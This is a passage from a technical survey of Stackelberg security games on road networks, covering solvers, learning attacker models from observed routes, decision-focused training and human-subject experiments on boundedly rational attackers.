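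Rahman and colleagues had the opposite experience with their decoy games on 8 and 16 nodes, where nearly all of the 50 starts converged. They gave the solver an exact formula for the gradient. Repeated solves agreed to within a hundredth of a point, and a full run took less than a second. Their game is close to the one that GOSAQ solves, but the defender incurs a cost for each decoy wherever the attack falls. This cost lies outside the ratio, so the argument that rules out local minima that are not global no longer holds. This may be why a few runs ended slightly above the minimum.

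Agreement among 50 starts is useful but not conclusive evidence that no better defence exists. If only one start in a hundred led to a better defence, 50 starts would miss it 60 per cent of the time. For 50 starts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, at least 6 per cent of starts must lead there.

Networks with several checkpoints in a row can easily fall below that threshold. One example is the ten districts that each had a single road with two possible places for a checkpoint and a budget of 0.8, which together gave 1,024 local minima. In one district, a random start followed by small downhill steps reaches the better minimum 57 per cent of the time. It does so in all ten districts at once about 0.4 per cent of the time, so 50 starts find the best defence in only one case out of six. The best of the 50 is still within 4 per cent of the minimum about four times in five. The runs would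 also end at different defences, so the defender could tell that the problem has many minima.

### Newer solvers

Recent solvers for general leader-follower games are faster but still guarantee only local solutions. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (2026) borrows a technique from control engineering that forces a system onto a chosen surface and keeps it there. Here the surface is the set of points that satisfy both players' conditions for an optimum. The algorithm also checks the curvature, so it doesn't settle on points that satisfy the conditions without being minima. It succeeded in all 500 random non-convex tests and took a median of 26 iterations, compared with 456 for the nearest methods that also succeeded in every test. Much of the algorithm handles a follower whose response the leader must compute by optimisation, whereas a logit attacker's response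 is an explicit formula.

According to Rahman and colleagues, Černý and colleagues applied Dinkelbach's method in 2020 to any game in which the payoffs fit in a table and the follower is a logit player. They solved the subproblems either by gradient search or by integer programming with explicit error bounds. Rahman and colleagues recommend this approach for larger games or when the defender needs a guarantee, but considered their own 50 starts sufficient for 16 nodes. Using it on a road network would first require a way to avoid writing out the table.

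There is probably no fast method with a strong guarantee for every kind of imperfect attacker. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) studies a follower who weighs risk instead of making logit errors. It proves that finding even an approximately best commitment is NP-hard once the allowed error is below a fixed constant, although the follower's exact response is easy to compute. The result doesn't apply to logit attackers.

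All of these algorithms need a formula for the attacker's behaviour, but the method in *Duel-based neuroevolutionary method for Stackelberg Security Games with boundedly rational Attacker* (Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2023) does not. It keeps a population of candidate defences, changes and combines them at random, and compares them in pairs. A neural network trained on past attacks picks the better defence in each pair, and the winners form the next generation. On 90 test games about inspecting network traffic, the method found better defences than existing exact and approximate solvers, and was about a hundred times faster than an integer-programming method. No method can beat an exact solver for the true game, so the exact solvers presumably assumed a perfectly rational attacker. The method doesn't guarantee an optimal defence, and its results are limited by how well the network compares defences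 that past attackers never faced.

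## Learning attractiveness from observed routes

The algorithms for choosing a defence take the attractiveness scores and the coverage weight as given. A real defender has to estimate them from past attackers' routes, which don't determine all of the values.

### What past routes can reveal

Suppose the records list every move that past attackers made, and let $m_{uv}$ be the number of moves from $u$ to $v$. Under local SUQR, without the term for risk further ahead, the log-likelihood of the record is

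$$\ell(\omega,\Phi)=\sum_u\sum_v m_{uv}\Big[-\omega x_{uv}+\Phi(v)-\ln\sum_{v'}e^{-\omega x_{uv'}+\Phi(v')}\Big].$$

The usual estimate is the scores and weight $\omega$ that maximize this sum. If the coverage changed over the years, the modeller adds up one such sum for each period. The probability of a trip also includes the chances of capture along the way, but these don't depend on $\Phi$ or $\omega$, so they don't affect the estimate. The log-likelihood is concave in the scores and the weight, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global, as it can in the defender's problem.

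At a junction $u$ whose exits lead to $a$ and $b$, and if no other junction leads to either, the best fit satisfies

$$\ln\frac{m_{ua}}{m_{ub}} = -\omega\,(x_{ua}-x_{ub})+\Phi(a)-\Phi(b).$$

Attractiveness affects the choice probabilities only through the difference between the two scores. If attackers went to $a$ 15 times and to $b$ 5 times, with equal coverage on both roads, the estimated difference is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, with a standard error of about 0.52. At a coverage weight of 4, an error of that size has the same effect on the choice probabilities as changing the coverage on one road by 0.13.

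If a junction has only one exit, attackers take it with probability 1 whatever its score, so that step adds nothing to the estimate. We can compare two nodes only if some junction leads to both of them, or if a chain of such comparisons links them. In a city with a perfect grid of two-way streets, we can colour the junctions like a chessboard, so that every exit leads to a junction of the other colour. The routes then let us compare junctions of the same colour, but not of different colours. Forecasts don't need the missing comparison while the map stays the same. But if the city opens a diagonal street, attackers at some junctions can choose between the two colours, and we can't predict from the old routes which they will prefer.

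The coverage weight is harder to estimate. Suppose the police have always covered the road to $a$ with probability 0.5 and the road to $b$ with probability 0.1, and attackers divide equally between them. Many combinations of coverage weight and relative attractiveness fit this record perfectly, but they give different forecasts for a new patrol plan with coverage of 0.3 on each road.

| Coverage weight $\omega$ | Difference in attractiveness that fits the record | Forecast share going to $a$ under equal coverage |
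|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 83% |

A few months of the new plan would help us estimate the weight $\omega$, but more years of the same patrols wouldn't. If 83 per cent of attackers went to $a$ under the new plan, we could conclude that $\omega$ is 4. Perrault and colleagues consider the weight easy to learn if the defender can try different coverages on the same targets. In their simulations with eight targets, the estimate quickly converged to the true value of 4.

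Real patrols do not vary at random, because police tend to guard the roads that smugglers like. If $a$ is 3 units more attractive than $b$ and $\omega$ is 4, then 80 per cent of smugglers take the road to $a$ despite its coverage of 0.5. A modeller who lacks data on the feature that makes $a$ attractive, and therefore treats the two roads as equally attractive, would estimate $\omega$ at −3.5, which would mean that checkpoints attract smugglers.

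Seizure records also overrepresent roads with more coverage. If smugglers use two roads equally, and the coverages are 0.4 and 0.1, the police make four seizures on the first road for every one on the second. A modeller who treats seizures as trips overstates the first road's attractiveness relative to the second's by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Dividing each road's seizures by its coverage corrects this, but the correction doesn't work for a road with no coverage, because the police make no seizures there.

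### How many past defences the data must include

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, ask how many different coverages a defender must have used before the observed attacks identify a logit attacker's parameters. The attacker chooses among $n$ targets, and target $t$ with coverage $x_t$ has score $w_t x_t + c_t$, so each target has its own coverage weight. Only differences between scores matter, so one constant can be set to zero, which leaves $2n-1$ unknowns. Each coverage gives $n-1$ equations, one for the odds of each other target against a reference target. Two coverages give $2n-2$ equations, one too few, and three give enough. With a single weight for all targets, as in SUQR, there are only $n$ unknowns, and two coverages are enough.

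The three coverages have to be different in the right way. For any target, we can plot its coverage against that of the reference target, which gives three points, one for each defence. The equations have a unique solution only if these points form a triangle and do not lie on a line. If $\nu$ is the smallest change in any target's coverage from one defence to another, and $A$ is twice the area of the smallest triangle, the number of attacks that guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, for each coverage, is proportional to

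$$\frac{1}{\rho\,(\varepsilon\,\nu A)^2}\,\ln\frac{n}{\delta},$$

where $\rho$ is the lowest probability with which the attacker picks any target. Small changes in patrols are therefore very expensive. Halving all the changes in coverage halves $\nu$ and divides $A$ by four, so the guarantee needs 64 times as many attacks.

The attacker's errors help the defender learn. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational attacker always hits the best target, so the defender learns about another target only after finding a coverage that makes that target the best. An attacker who errs hits every target occasionally, which reveals how attractive each one is.

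The result assumes that the score is linear in coverage. If the score can be any function whose slope is at most $L$, the proof by Haghtalab and colleagues uses $24L/\varepsilon + 1$ coverages. For a maximum slope of 4 and an error of 0.5, that is 193 coverages, some of which must protect certain targets with exactly equal probability. The formula for the number of attacks then gives more than $10^{380}$. They consider this version mainly of theoretical interest.

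Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, use a different standard, probably approximately correct learning. They assume that past coverages come from some fixed distribution, and they measure the model's accuracy on new cases from the same distribution. For SUQR with $T$ targets, the number of attacks needed grows like $T\log T$, so going from 100 to 200 targets takes about 2.3 times as much data. The guarantee doesn't cover defences unlike those in the record, and the best defence may well be one of these. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain why models in earlier work predicted attacks well but led to poor defences. They advise collecting responses to a variety of coverages instead of many attacks against a few. Haghtalab and colleagues can manage with three coverages because they assume a formula that extends from the observed coverages to all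 the others, so their predictions for those others will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

Both papers are about choosing among targets. Under local SUQR, an attacker makes a small choice of the same kind at each junction, so their counting applies to each junction separately. A junction that attackers seldom reach will have badly estimated scores, however long the whole record is.

### From features to scores

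One remedy for thin data is to assume that similar places have similar attractiveness. Each node $v$ has a list of features $\xi_v$, such as the value of a target there or how easy the node is to reach, and a graph neural network turns the features into a score. In a common design, every layer of the network updates each node's list of numbers $h_v$ using those of its neighbours:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_v + W_2\sum_{u\ \text{next to}\ v} h_u\Big).$$

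Training adjusts the weights in the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last of these layers, ordinary neural network layers turn each node's list into the single number $\Phi(v)$.

In a small example, roads connect a target $t$ to $a$, $a$ to $b$, and $b$ to $c$. The only feature is the target's value, 8 at $t$ and 0 elsewhere. If each layer adds half of each neighbour's number to a node's own, the numbers at $t, a, b, c$ are 8, 4, 0, 0 after one layer and 10, 8, 2, 0 after two. Information moves one road per layer, so after two layers the target affects $b$ but not $c$.

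Because the same weights apply at every node, the neural network can score junctions that no recorded attacker reached, or a whole new map. It also compares junctions whose relative attractiveness can't be identified from the routes, such as black and white junctions on a grid. These comparisons depend on the assumption that the features mean the same thing everywhere, which can't be checked against the recorded routes.

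### Training for accuracy or for the defence

In two-stage learning, the modeller first trains the neural network to predict attackers' moves as accurately as possible, then passes the scores to a solver that chooses the coverage. Wang and colleagues measure accuracy either by the distance between the predicted and true tables of moves, or by comparing the predicted probabilities of whole routes with a sample of real routes. Under local SUQR, comparing routes amounts to maximising the likelihood above.

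An accuracy score treats errors of the same size alike, but their consequences for the defender can differ greatly. Perrault and colleagues analyse a game in which the defender divides one guard between two targets and the attacker is perfectly rational. In the table, the attacker values the targets at 0.7 and 0.3. The second and third rows have errors of equal size in opposite directions.

| Defender's estimate of the attacker's values | Coverage | Loss if each target costs the defender 1 | Loss if the targets cost 0.7 and 0.3 |
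|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 (correct) | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The attacker hits whichever target the defender has undervalued. If the defender loses the same amount from an attack on either target, overrating the first sends the attacker to the second, which is nearly unguarded. If the defender's losses match the attacker's gains, overrating the first target does less harm than underrating it. The accuracy score doesn't include the defender's losses, so it doesn't show which error is worse.

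Game-focused learning instead trains the network on the expected loss from the defence that its scores lead to. Unlike in two-stage learning, the network will suggest coverages during training that the defender has never used, and the record doesn't show how attackers would have responded to them. Perrault and colleagues solve this problem by using the form of SUQR, in which coverage and attractiveness are separate terms. If 60 per cent of attackers chose a target with coverage 0.5 and 40 per cent chose one with coverage 0.2, and $\omega$ is 4, the first target is more attractive by $\ln 1.5 + 4 \times 0.3$, or 1.6. For coverages of 0.6 and 0.1, the model then forecasts that 40 per cent will choose the first. The method needs a reliable estimate of $\omega$, which requires past coverage that varied.

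In simulations with 8 and 24 targets, Perrault and colleagues found that the game-focused method led to better defences when there were few training games, few recorded attacks and many features. A two-stage model tuned for small samples did better with few features, and caught up as the data grew. On choices made by human players, the game-focused models had prediction errors 2 to 20 per cent higher than the two-stage models but still led to better defences. Their errors were smaller on the targets that contributed most to the expected loss and larger on the rest. The players never faced the new defences. Perrault and colleagues scored the defences against SUQR attackers fitted to the players' choices, so the comparison assumes that SUQR correctly describes how people react to coverage.

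### Differentiating through the defender's problem

Training the network on the defender's loss requires knowing how a small change in the network's weights $\theta$ would change that loss. The weights determine the scores, which determine the defence, which determines the loss. The step from scores to defence is hard to differentiate because a solver finds the defence by trial and improvement and gives no formula for it.

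Wang and colleagues use a method from Perrault and colleagues. Let $f(x,\hat q)$ be the expected loss from coverage $x$ against the predicted attacker $\hat q$, and let $q^*$ be the true attacker. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the scores from the features, and from them the predicted attacker $\hat q$.
2. Find a local minimum $x^*$ of $f(x,\hat q)$ with a general-purpose solver.
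3. Near $x^*$, replace the loss with the quadratic function $\tfrac12 x^\top H x + p^\top x$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $x^*$ and $p$ is chosen so that the slope at $x^*$ is also right.
4. Work out how the minimum of the quadratic moves when $p$ changes.
5. Multiply the links together and adjust the weights to reduce the true loss:

$$\frac{d f(x^*,q^*)}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f(x^*,q^*)}{\partial x^*}\;\frac{dx^*}{dp}\;\frac{dp}{d\theta}.$$

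For the fourth step, consider the conditions that hold at a minimum. If two roads have coverage strictly between 0 and 1, moving a little coverage from one to the other can't lower the loss, so the loss must have the same slope in both. Calling this common slope $-\nu$ gives $Hx+p+\nu\mathbf 1=0$ for the partly covered roads, and the coverages must still add up to the budget. Differentiating both conditions gives a set of linear equations,

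$$\begin{pmatrix}H&\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^\top&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}dx\\ d\nu\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-dp\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and solving them shows how the coverage responds to a change in $p$. Roads with coverage of exactly 0 or 1 generally stay there when $p$ changes slightly.

On the two parallel roads, with coverage of $\tfrac12+d$ and $\tfrac12-d$ and with $\omega=4$, the expected loss is $\tfrac12+d\tanh(4d-\delta/2)$, where $\delta$ is the first road's lead in attractiveness. Suppose the learned scores give $\delta=0$ but the true value is $\delta=1$. The solver then returns the even split, $d=0$. The second derivative of its loss there is 8, so adding a small slope $p$ moves the minimum to about $d=-p/8$. Raising the learned $\delta$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the slope at $d=0$ by $-\varepsilon/2$, and therefore moves $d$ by about $\varepsilon/16$. Against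 the true attacker, the slope of the loss at $d=0$ is $\tanh(-\tfrac12)$, or about −0.46. The gradient of the true loss with respect to the learned $\delta$ is therefore −0.46/16, or about −0.03, so the training step raises $\delta$. When the learned $\delta$ reaches 1, the solver chooses $d=0.064$, which minimizes the true loss, and the gradient is zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient is zero whenever the predicted attacker matches the true one. Training that reaches the right answer therefore stays there, but it may stop elsewhere first because the loss is not convex in the network's scores.

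To compute fewer second derivatives, Wang and colleagues pick a random block of roads at each step and differentiate only within it, holding the coverage of all other roads fixed. Their blocks contain half as many roads as the map has nodes. On a map the size of southern Mumbai, this would leave about 8,000 second derivatives instead of 180,000. However, any coverage a road gains must then come from another road in the block. If 100 partly covered roads have the same curvature and don't affect one another, a block of ten understates each road's response by about 9 per cent, and a block of one shows no response. Of three ways to draw the block, picking roads with probability proportional to their coverage converges fastest.

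The proofs for the block method assume that the loss has positive curvature in every direction at a local minimum. This assumption can fail when the minimum is at the edge of what the budget allows. On the single road with two stretches, where both minima put all the coverage on one stretch, the loss has negative curvature throughout. A small change in the scores then doesn't change the defence, so the true gradient is zero even if the scores are badly wrong.

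In such cases, it helps to add an accuracy term. Wang and colleagues add the two-stage loss to the game-focused loss and multiply its weight by 0.95 after every pass through the training data, so the weight halves in about 14 passes and falls to 0.6 per cent after 100. Early in training, the network mostly learns to predict moves, and the two-stage loss provides a useful gradient everywhere. Later, training mainly improves the defence.

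### Fifty synthetic maps

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on 50 synthetic instances, with 35 for training, 5 for choosing the best version of the neural network and 10 for testing. Some of the maps imitate road networks, with nodes at random points in a square and roads between those close together. Others consist of communities with many links inside and few between them. Each map has 5 sources, 5 targets, each carrying a loss of 5 to 10 for the defender, and a budget of two checkpoints. The attackers follow local SUQR with $\omega=4$ and don't look ahead. For each instance, they drew a random past coverage and simulated 100 attacks. They produced the node features by passing the true scores through a random graph network and adding noise.

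They measured regret, the loss from the chosen defence minus the lowest loss possible with full knowledge of the attacker. The block method with the accuracy term had significantly lower regret than two-stage learning, and the gap grew with larger maps and noisier features. Within a 48-hour training limit, the full gradient could handle maps of up to 40 nodes, and the block method handled 80. Without the accuracy term, the block method gave somewhat worse defences than the full gradient.

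The simulated attackers follow the same model that the network is fitted to, so the experiment can't show whether local SUQR describes real smugglers. The past coverage was also random, so the experiment avoids the problem of police guarding the most attractive roads.

The way the test measures the loss is a less obvious problem. To imitate real data, Wang and colleagues rebuild the "true" attacker from the 100 simulated routes and evaluate a defence against it, instead of using the simulated attackers' true scores. The rebuilt attacker's probability of moving from $u$ to $v$ is the share of recorded departures from $u$ that went to $v$, a formula with no term for the new coverage. If the software follows this formula, the test attackers don't react to any new defence, although attackers in the model that the network learns do.

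Suppose that 70 per cent of past attackers choosing between the same two parallel roads took the first when both had equal coverage.

| Coverage of the two roads | Loss if the shares stay at 70 and 30 per cent | Loss if attackers react |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

The second row is the best defence against attackers who react, and a network with perfectly accurate scores would lead to it. With fixed shares, the third row looks far better. Game-focused training on fixed shares would therefore push the first road's lead in attractiveness from its true value of 0.85 to about 6.1, where the solver moves all the coverage to that road. That defence would be nearly useless against attackers who react. This effect could explain some of game-focused training's reported advantage over two-stage learning, but we can't tell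 how much from the published results.

### Surrogates and energy functions

Two later methods were tested on the same kind of game. In the paper on surrogates, also from 2020, Wang and colleagues shrink the defender's problem instead of its derivatives. They write the coverage as $x=Py$, where $y$ has a tenth as many entries as there are roads, so on a map with 600 roads the solver chooses 60 numbers. Each entry of $y$ controls a bundle of roads, and the matrix $P$ sets how much coverage each road in the bundle receives. Training adjusts $P$ together with the network, and in one 50-node example the bundles came to concentrate on sets of roads that separate the sources from the targets.

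This method had lower regret on the network game than two-stage learning, the full gradient and the block method, and it trained much faster than the last two. Wang and colleagues think bundling helps because it spreads the gradient over many roads, so training is less likely to stall on a plateau. The matrix $P$ has one row for each road, so the bundles are useful only on the map they were trained for. The test is also sounder than the earlier one because the loss depends on the true attractiveness scores and the new coverage, so the attackers react to that coverage.

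*End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model* (Kong, Cui and colleagues, 2022) avoids solving the defender's problem during training by computing the best defence for each training example once, beforehand. The network's predictions give each possible defence $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, where the energy $E(x)$ is the expected loss that the network predicts for $x$. Training raises the probability of the best defence and lowers that of other defences sampled at random near it. A second term in the training loss matches the probabilities of all defences to those implied by the true losses, so that the network learns the overall shape of the loss and not only its lowest point.

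On the network game, the energy method's loss was competitive with that of the surrogate method, and lower than those of the block method and two-stage learning. Training takes longer, however, because each sampled defence needs its own matrix inversion. Kong and colleagues found that the block method did worse than two-stage learning, which they attribute to inaccurate gradients. In the original experiments, the version of the block method that beat two-stage learning included the accuracy term, and the attackers in the test apparently didn't react to the new defence. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

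These scores date from 2020 and 2022 and come from small synthetic maps. The surrogate and energy methods also assume that the training data contain the true attractiveness of every node. A police force has only routes or seizures, so it would first have to estimate attractiveness from them, and the estimates would have all the gaps that the likelihood leaves. Wang and colleagues note that a network trained for one decision may transfer poorly to others, whereas a model trained only to predict can serve several purposes.

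### When the evader is the learner

In Hartmann and Naghizadeh's 2026 paper, the evader learns instead of the defender, and game-focused learning, which they call decision-focused, can do worse than plain prediction. The evader predicts the unknown road costs from features and takes the route with the lowest predicted cost. The interdictor knows both the true costs and the evader's predictions, and adds delays to a few roads to make the evader's journey as costly as possible. The evader sees the delays before setting out.

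An example with two routes shows the failure. Suppose the true costs are 12 for route A and 8 for route B, and the evader's model predicts 11 and 9. The evader correctly chooses B, so the decision-focused loss is zero and training leaves the predictions unchanged. The interdictor then adds a delay of 3 to route B. B is still better, with a true cost of 11 against 12 for A, but the model now predicts 12 for B and 11 for A, so the evader takes A. The loss depended only on which route had the lower cost, but after the delay the evader's choice also depended on the size of the gap. Plain prediction training pushes the predicted gap towards the true one, because it penalises every error in the costs.

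As a remedy, Hartmann and Naghizadeh propose training on examples that already include delays, either on random roads or on the roads where delays would hurt a fully informed evader most. They compared the methods on a grid of 25 nodes and on the road network of Anaheim, California, which has 416 nodes and 914 roads. The costs were synthetic, and a setting called the degree controlled how complicated the link between features and costs was. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each method's average extra cost over the best possible route and that of plain prediction when the interdictor is active.

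| Network and degree | Decision-focused training | Trained with random delays | Trained with worst-case delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, degree 3 | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| Grid, degree 8 | 13 worse | 3 better | 6 better |
| Anaheim, degree 10 | worse | worse | worse |
| Anaheim, degree 12 | 100 better | 110 better | 150 better |

Decision-focused training clearly fails against an interdictor on the grid at degree 8, although it is better than plain prediction when nobody interferes. On the Anaheim network at degree 12, the costs are too complicated for the evader's small neural network to predict well, and training for the choice of route helps even against an interdictor. At degree 10, plain prediction beats all three of the other methods, so adding delays to the training doesn't always solve the problem. These results come from only five simulations per setting.

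Hartmann and Naghizadeh don't test a learning defender, and they cite the work of Perrault and colleagues and the 2020 paper on network security games as the closest research on that side. The evader's training failed because its loss left out the opponent's move, so whether a defender's training fails in the same way depends on whether its loss includes that move. A defender moves first and its loss depends on the attacker's response, so training against attackers who react to the new coverage includes the opponent's move. Perrault and colleagues train this way, as does the surrogate paper. Training against attackers rebuilt from fixed route shares leaves the response out, and in the example with two parallel roads it produces a defence with a loss of 0.30 in training and 0.96 in use.

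A learning defender also has a milder version of the same problem, even if the attackers in training do react. Perrault and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets, which the attacker values at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The defender loses the same amount at each. If the defender estimates the values at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the best defence is still to divide the guard between the first two targets, so game-focused training doesn't correct the error. If the defender later gets a second guard and uses the same estimate, it keeps one guard on each of the first two targets permanently. The attacker then always attacks the third target, and the defender loses 1, compared with 0.25 under the correct values. Training with several different budgets would expose the error, much as delays do for the evader.

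## How well the models predict attackers, and what a wrong model costs

Most evidence on attacker models comes from online games in which people play the attacker for small sums of money. The experimenters fit a model to some players' choices, compute a defence from it, and let other players attack that defence. The results are clearest when the attacker picks one target from a short list.

### Choosing one target

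Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) used the same airport game as Nguyen and colleagues, which shows the eight targets as gates. Their paper, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, extends a 2011 conference paper. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players earned 50 cents plus one cent per point and learned their results only at the end.

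The study compared ten defences on seven payoff tables. The three that assumed a quantal attacker all led to significantly smaller losses than the classical defence, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, in six of the tables. In all seven, they also beat a worst-case defence, which prepares for whichever attack hurts the defender most. Defences that assumed attackers follow prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains, mostly did worse than these three.

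In games that the experimenters had not used for fitting, 67 per cent of players did not choose the target with the highest expected payoff. Quantal response and best response both predict that target as the most likely choice, so that prediction is wrong equally often for both. Quantal response better predicts how often players choose the other targets. The distance between the forecast and actual shares of attacks, which is zero for a perfect forecast, was about 0.23 for quantal response and 0.76 for best response.

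Some choices looked like plain mistakes, and they could cause the defender large losses. About 10 per cent of players attacked a target that offered them a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. COBRA, an earlier defence that guards against any choice within a fixed margin of the attacker's best, gave this target coverage of at most 0.05 because it fell outside the margin. The defender lost 6 points for each successful attack there.

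Players were also drawn to the target with the least coverage. Yang and colleagues added a bonus for that target to the quantal model and tested the result on 80 more people. In two payoff tables where the least covered target was valuable to the defender, more than 10 per cent of players attacked it under the ordinary quantal defences. The new defence covered that target better, and nobody attacked it. In two other tables, where a successful attack on that target took only one point from the defender, the defences did about equally well.

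Defences based on SUQR also beat the classical one. Nguyen and colleagues tested a SUQR defence on 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, and it led to smaller losses than the classical defence in all 22 payoff tables, significantly so in 19. In a larger game with 24 targets and 9 guards, Yang reports a significant advantage for SUQR in all 22 tables. Cooney, Wang and colleagues studied a game about insider attacks, where the defender can also send a deceptive warning to persuade an attacker to withdraw. They found that defences using learned models of the attacker did better than one that assumed a rational attacker.

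### Choosing a route

Choosing a route is harder than choosing a gate, because the attacker has to combine the risks on several roads. The 2012 route experiments in Yang's thesis used three small graphs and a single checkpoint. Forty people played each of 40 combinations of graph and defence, for 1,600 choices in total. Yang fitted several models to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

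With only one checkpoint, the chance of capture on a route is exactly the sum of its roads' coverages. But a model that scored routes by this sum predicted players' routes less accurately than one that scored them only by their most heavily guarded road. (The formula printed beside that feature picks out the least guarded road, which is probably a mistake.) Quantal response with expected payoffs gave the route a player took a typical probability of about 43 per cent, and the model that used the most heavily guarded road gave it about 47 per cent.

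Suppose two routes lead to the same reward, one a single road with coverage 0.25 and the other three roads with coverage 0.1 each. The second route is riskier, at 30 per cent against 25, but with Yang's fitted weight of −9.95 on the coverage of the most guarded road, 82 per cent of attackers would take it. A second fitted model gives total coverage a weight of −10.6 and the number of roads a weight of +1.04. Players therefore also preferred the longer of two routes with the same total coverage, and an extra road made up for about 0.1 of added coverage.

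A maximum of several coverages doesn't add up along the route, so it doesn't fit easily into the recursion behind path-level logit. Results from three small graphs can't establish how smugglers judge a hundred-kilometre trip, but they suggest that adding up coverage poorly describes how people see risk.

Ford and colleagues ran a larger experiment with several checkpoints. They drew 15 random graphs that resemble road networks, each with two sources, three targets worth 3, 5 and 8 points, and at most 30 edges. They recruited 551 people and kept the 394 who finished every graph and avoided routes that were certain to fail. Each person faced one defence throughout. They fitted quantal response and three versions of SUQR separately for each graph, using about 33 choices per fit, and tested the resulting defences on new players.

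They tested whether the models that predicted best also gave the best defences. For each graph and each set of test data, they calculated the correlation between the models' prediction errors and how well the resulting defences performed. They counted a comparison as reliable if smaller errors went with better results and the correlation was stronger than 0.7. Between 22 and 24 per cent of the comparisons on networks were reliable, depending on the measure of error, compared with 85 to 91 per cent for Nguyen and colleagues' game with 24 targets.

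The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the target game had only two models to compare and the correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. If accuracy were unrelated to the quality of the defence, half of those comparisons would still count as reliable. On the networks, where most comparisons had between three and six models, roughly one in ten would count as reliable by chance. So accuracy was a good guide in the target game and a weak one on the networks, though probably still useful.

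Ford and colleagues checked whether the small samples were to blame, and found that most models' errors had levelled off by 33 choices. The variety of the data mattered more. They first trained the models on choices against a worst-case defence, which tends to make all the routes to a given target equally risky. In 11 of the 15 graphs, players faced only three distinct combinations of risk and reward, one for each target, which makes it hard to estimate how strongly coverage deters people. Training on choices against a SUQR defence, which offered 86 distinct combinations across all the graphs instead of 50, doubled the share of reliable comparisons.

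This finding led to the work on game-focused learning. *Decision-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) extends the example of equal errors with unequal losses from a perfectly rational attacker to a quantal one. For an estimate that is off by 0.1 when the target values add up to 1, one version of the paper's bound requires a rationality parameter of about 120. That would be about 12 on the payoff scale of the airport game, where the estimates for human players were below 1. The bound is therefore of little use for attackers as erratic as those players, and Ford and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about them.

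Experiments such as *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* leave the same question open. Ford and colleagues point out that such work compares predictions without testing the defences that follow from them.

### Evidence from the field

The Coast Guard's use of PROTECT in Boston shows that officers can carry out patrols planned for a quantal attacker. It is weak evidence about the attacker model, because attacks on a port are too rare for anyone to compare their distribution with the model's predictions.

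Poaching is a more promising setting for testing these models, since rangers find snares every week. Yang's thesis applies SUQR to patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda and lets poachers differ in how they weigh risk and reward. The estimates of those differences come from experiments with 760 people, and the evaluation is a simulation of 64 square kilometres of the park. The simulation shows how patrols could improve as rangers collect data, if poachers behave like the participants. A test on real poaching would fit the model to snares found in some seasons and forecast where rangers will find them in the next, ideally after the rangers had changed their patrols.

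### Limiting the harm instead of predicting the attacker

If the attacker model may be wrong, the defender can try to do without one. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, propose an algorithm called MATCH, published in 2012, which limits how much any mistake by the attacker can hurt the defender. Let $u_t(x)$ be the attacker's expected payoff from target $t$ and $\ell_t(x)$ the defender's expected loss if the attack falls there. If $t^*$ is the attacker's best target, MATCH finds the coverage with the smallest $r$ such that $\ell_{t^*}(x) \le r$ and, for every other target that isn't fully covered,

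$$\ell_t(x) - r \;\le\; \beta\,\big(u_{t^*}(x) - u_t(x)\big).$$

When an attacker deviates from the best target, the defender's extra loss can be at most $\beta$ times the payoff the attacker gives up. With $\beta = 1$, if the attacker loses one point by a mistake, the defender loses at most one extra point. A very large $\beta$ gives the classical defence, and $\beta = 0$ gives the worst-case one. The permitted loss grows gradually with the size of the mistake, which avoids the kind of cut-off that hurt COBRA. The method needs the attacker's payoffs, but not the probabilities of the attacker's choices.

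The two-road smuggling example shows how the defences differ. With $\beta = 1$, MATCH places the single checkpoint on the road to A with probability 0.73. The table gives the defender's expected loss against smugglers with different levels of rationality.

| Defence | Coverage of the road to A | Perfectly rational | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 1$ | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.61 | 1.22 | 1.94 | 2.49 | 2.56 |
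| MATCH, $\beta = 1$ | 0.73 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.73 | 2.09 |
| Quantal, planned for $\lambda = 1$ | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Worst-case | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The quantal defence does best against the smuggler it was planned for. MATCH does better against a smuggler with $\lambda = 10$, because the quantal defence uses coverage to guard against mistakes that this smuggler rarely makes. The classical defence does best only against a smuggler who never makes mistakes.

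Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with a quantal defence on 104 payoff tables, again in the airport game, with 363 people playing 8,823 games. The researchers chose 100 of the tables to cover the range from similar to very different defences. MATCH did significantly better on 42 of these and the quantal defence on 6, with no significant difference on the other 52. MATCH also ran orders of magnitude faster, because it solves a mixed-integer linear programme.

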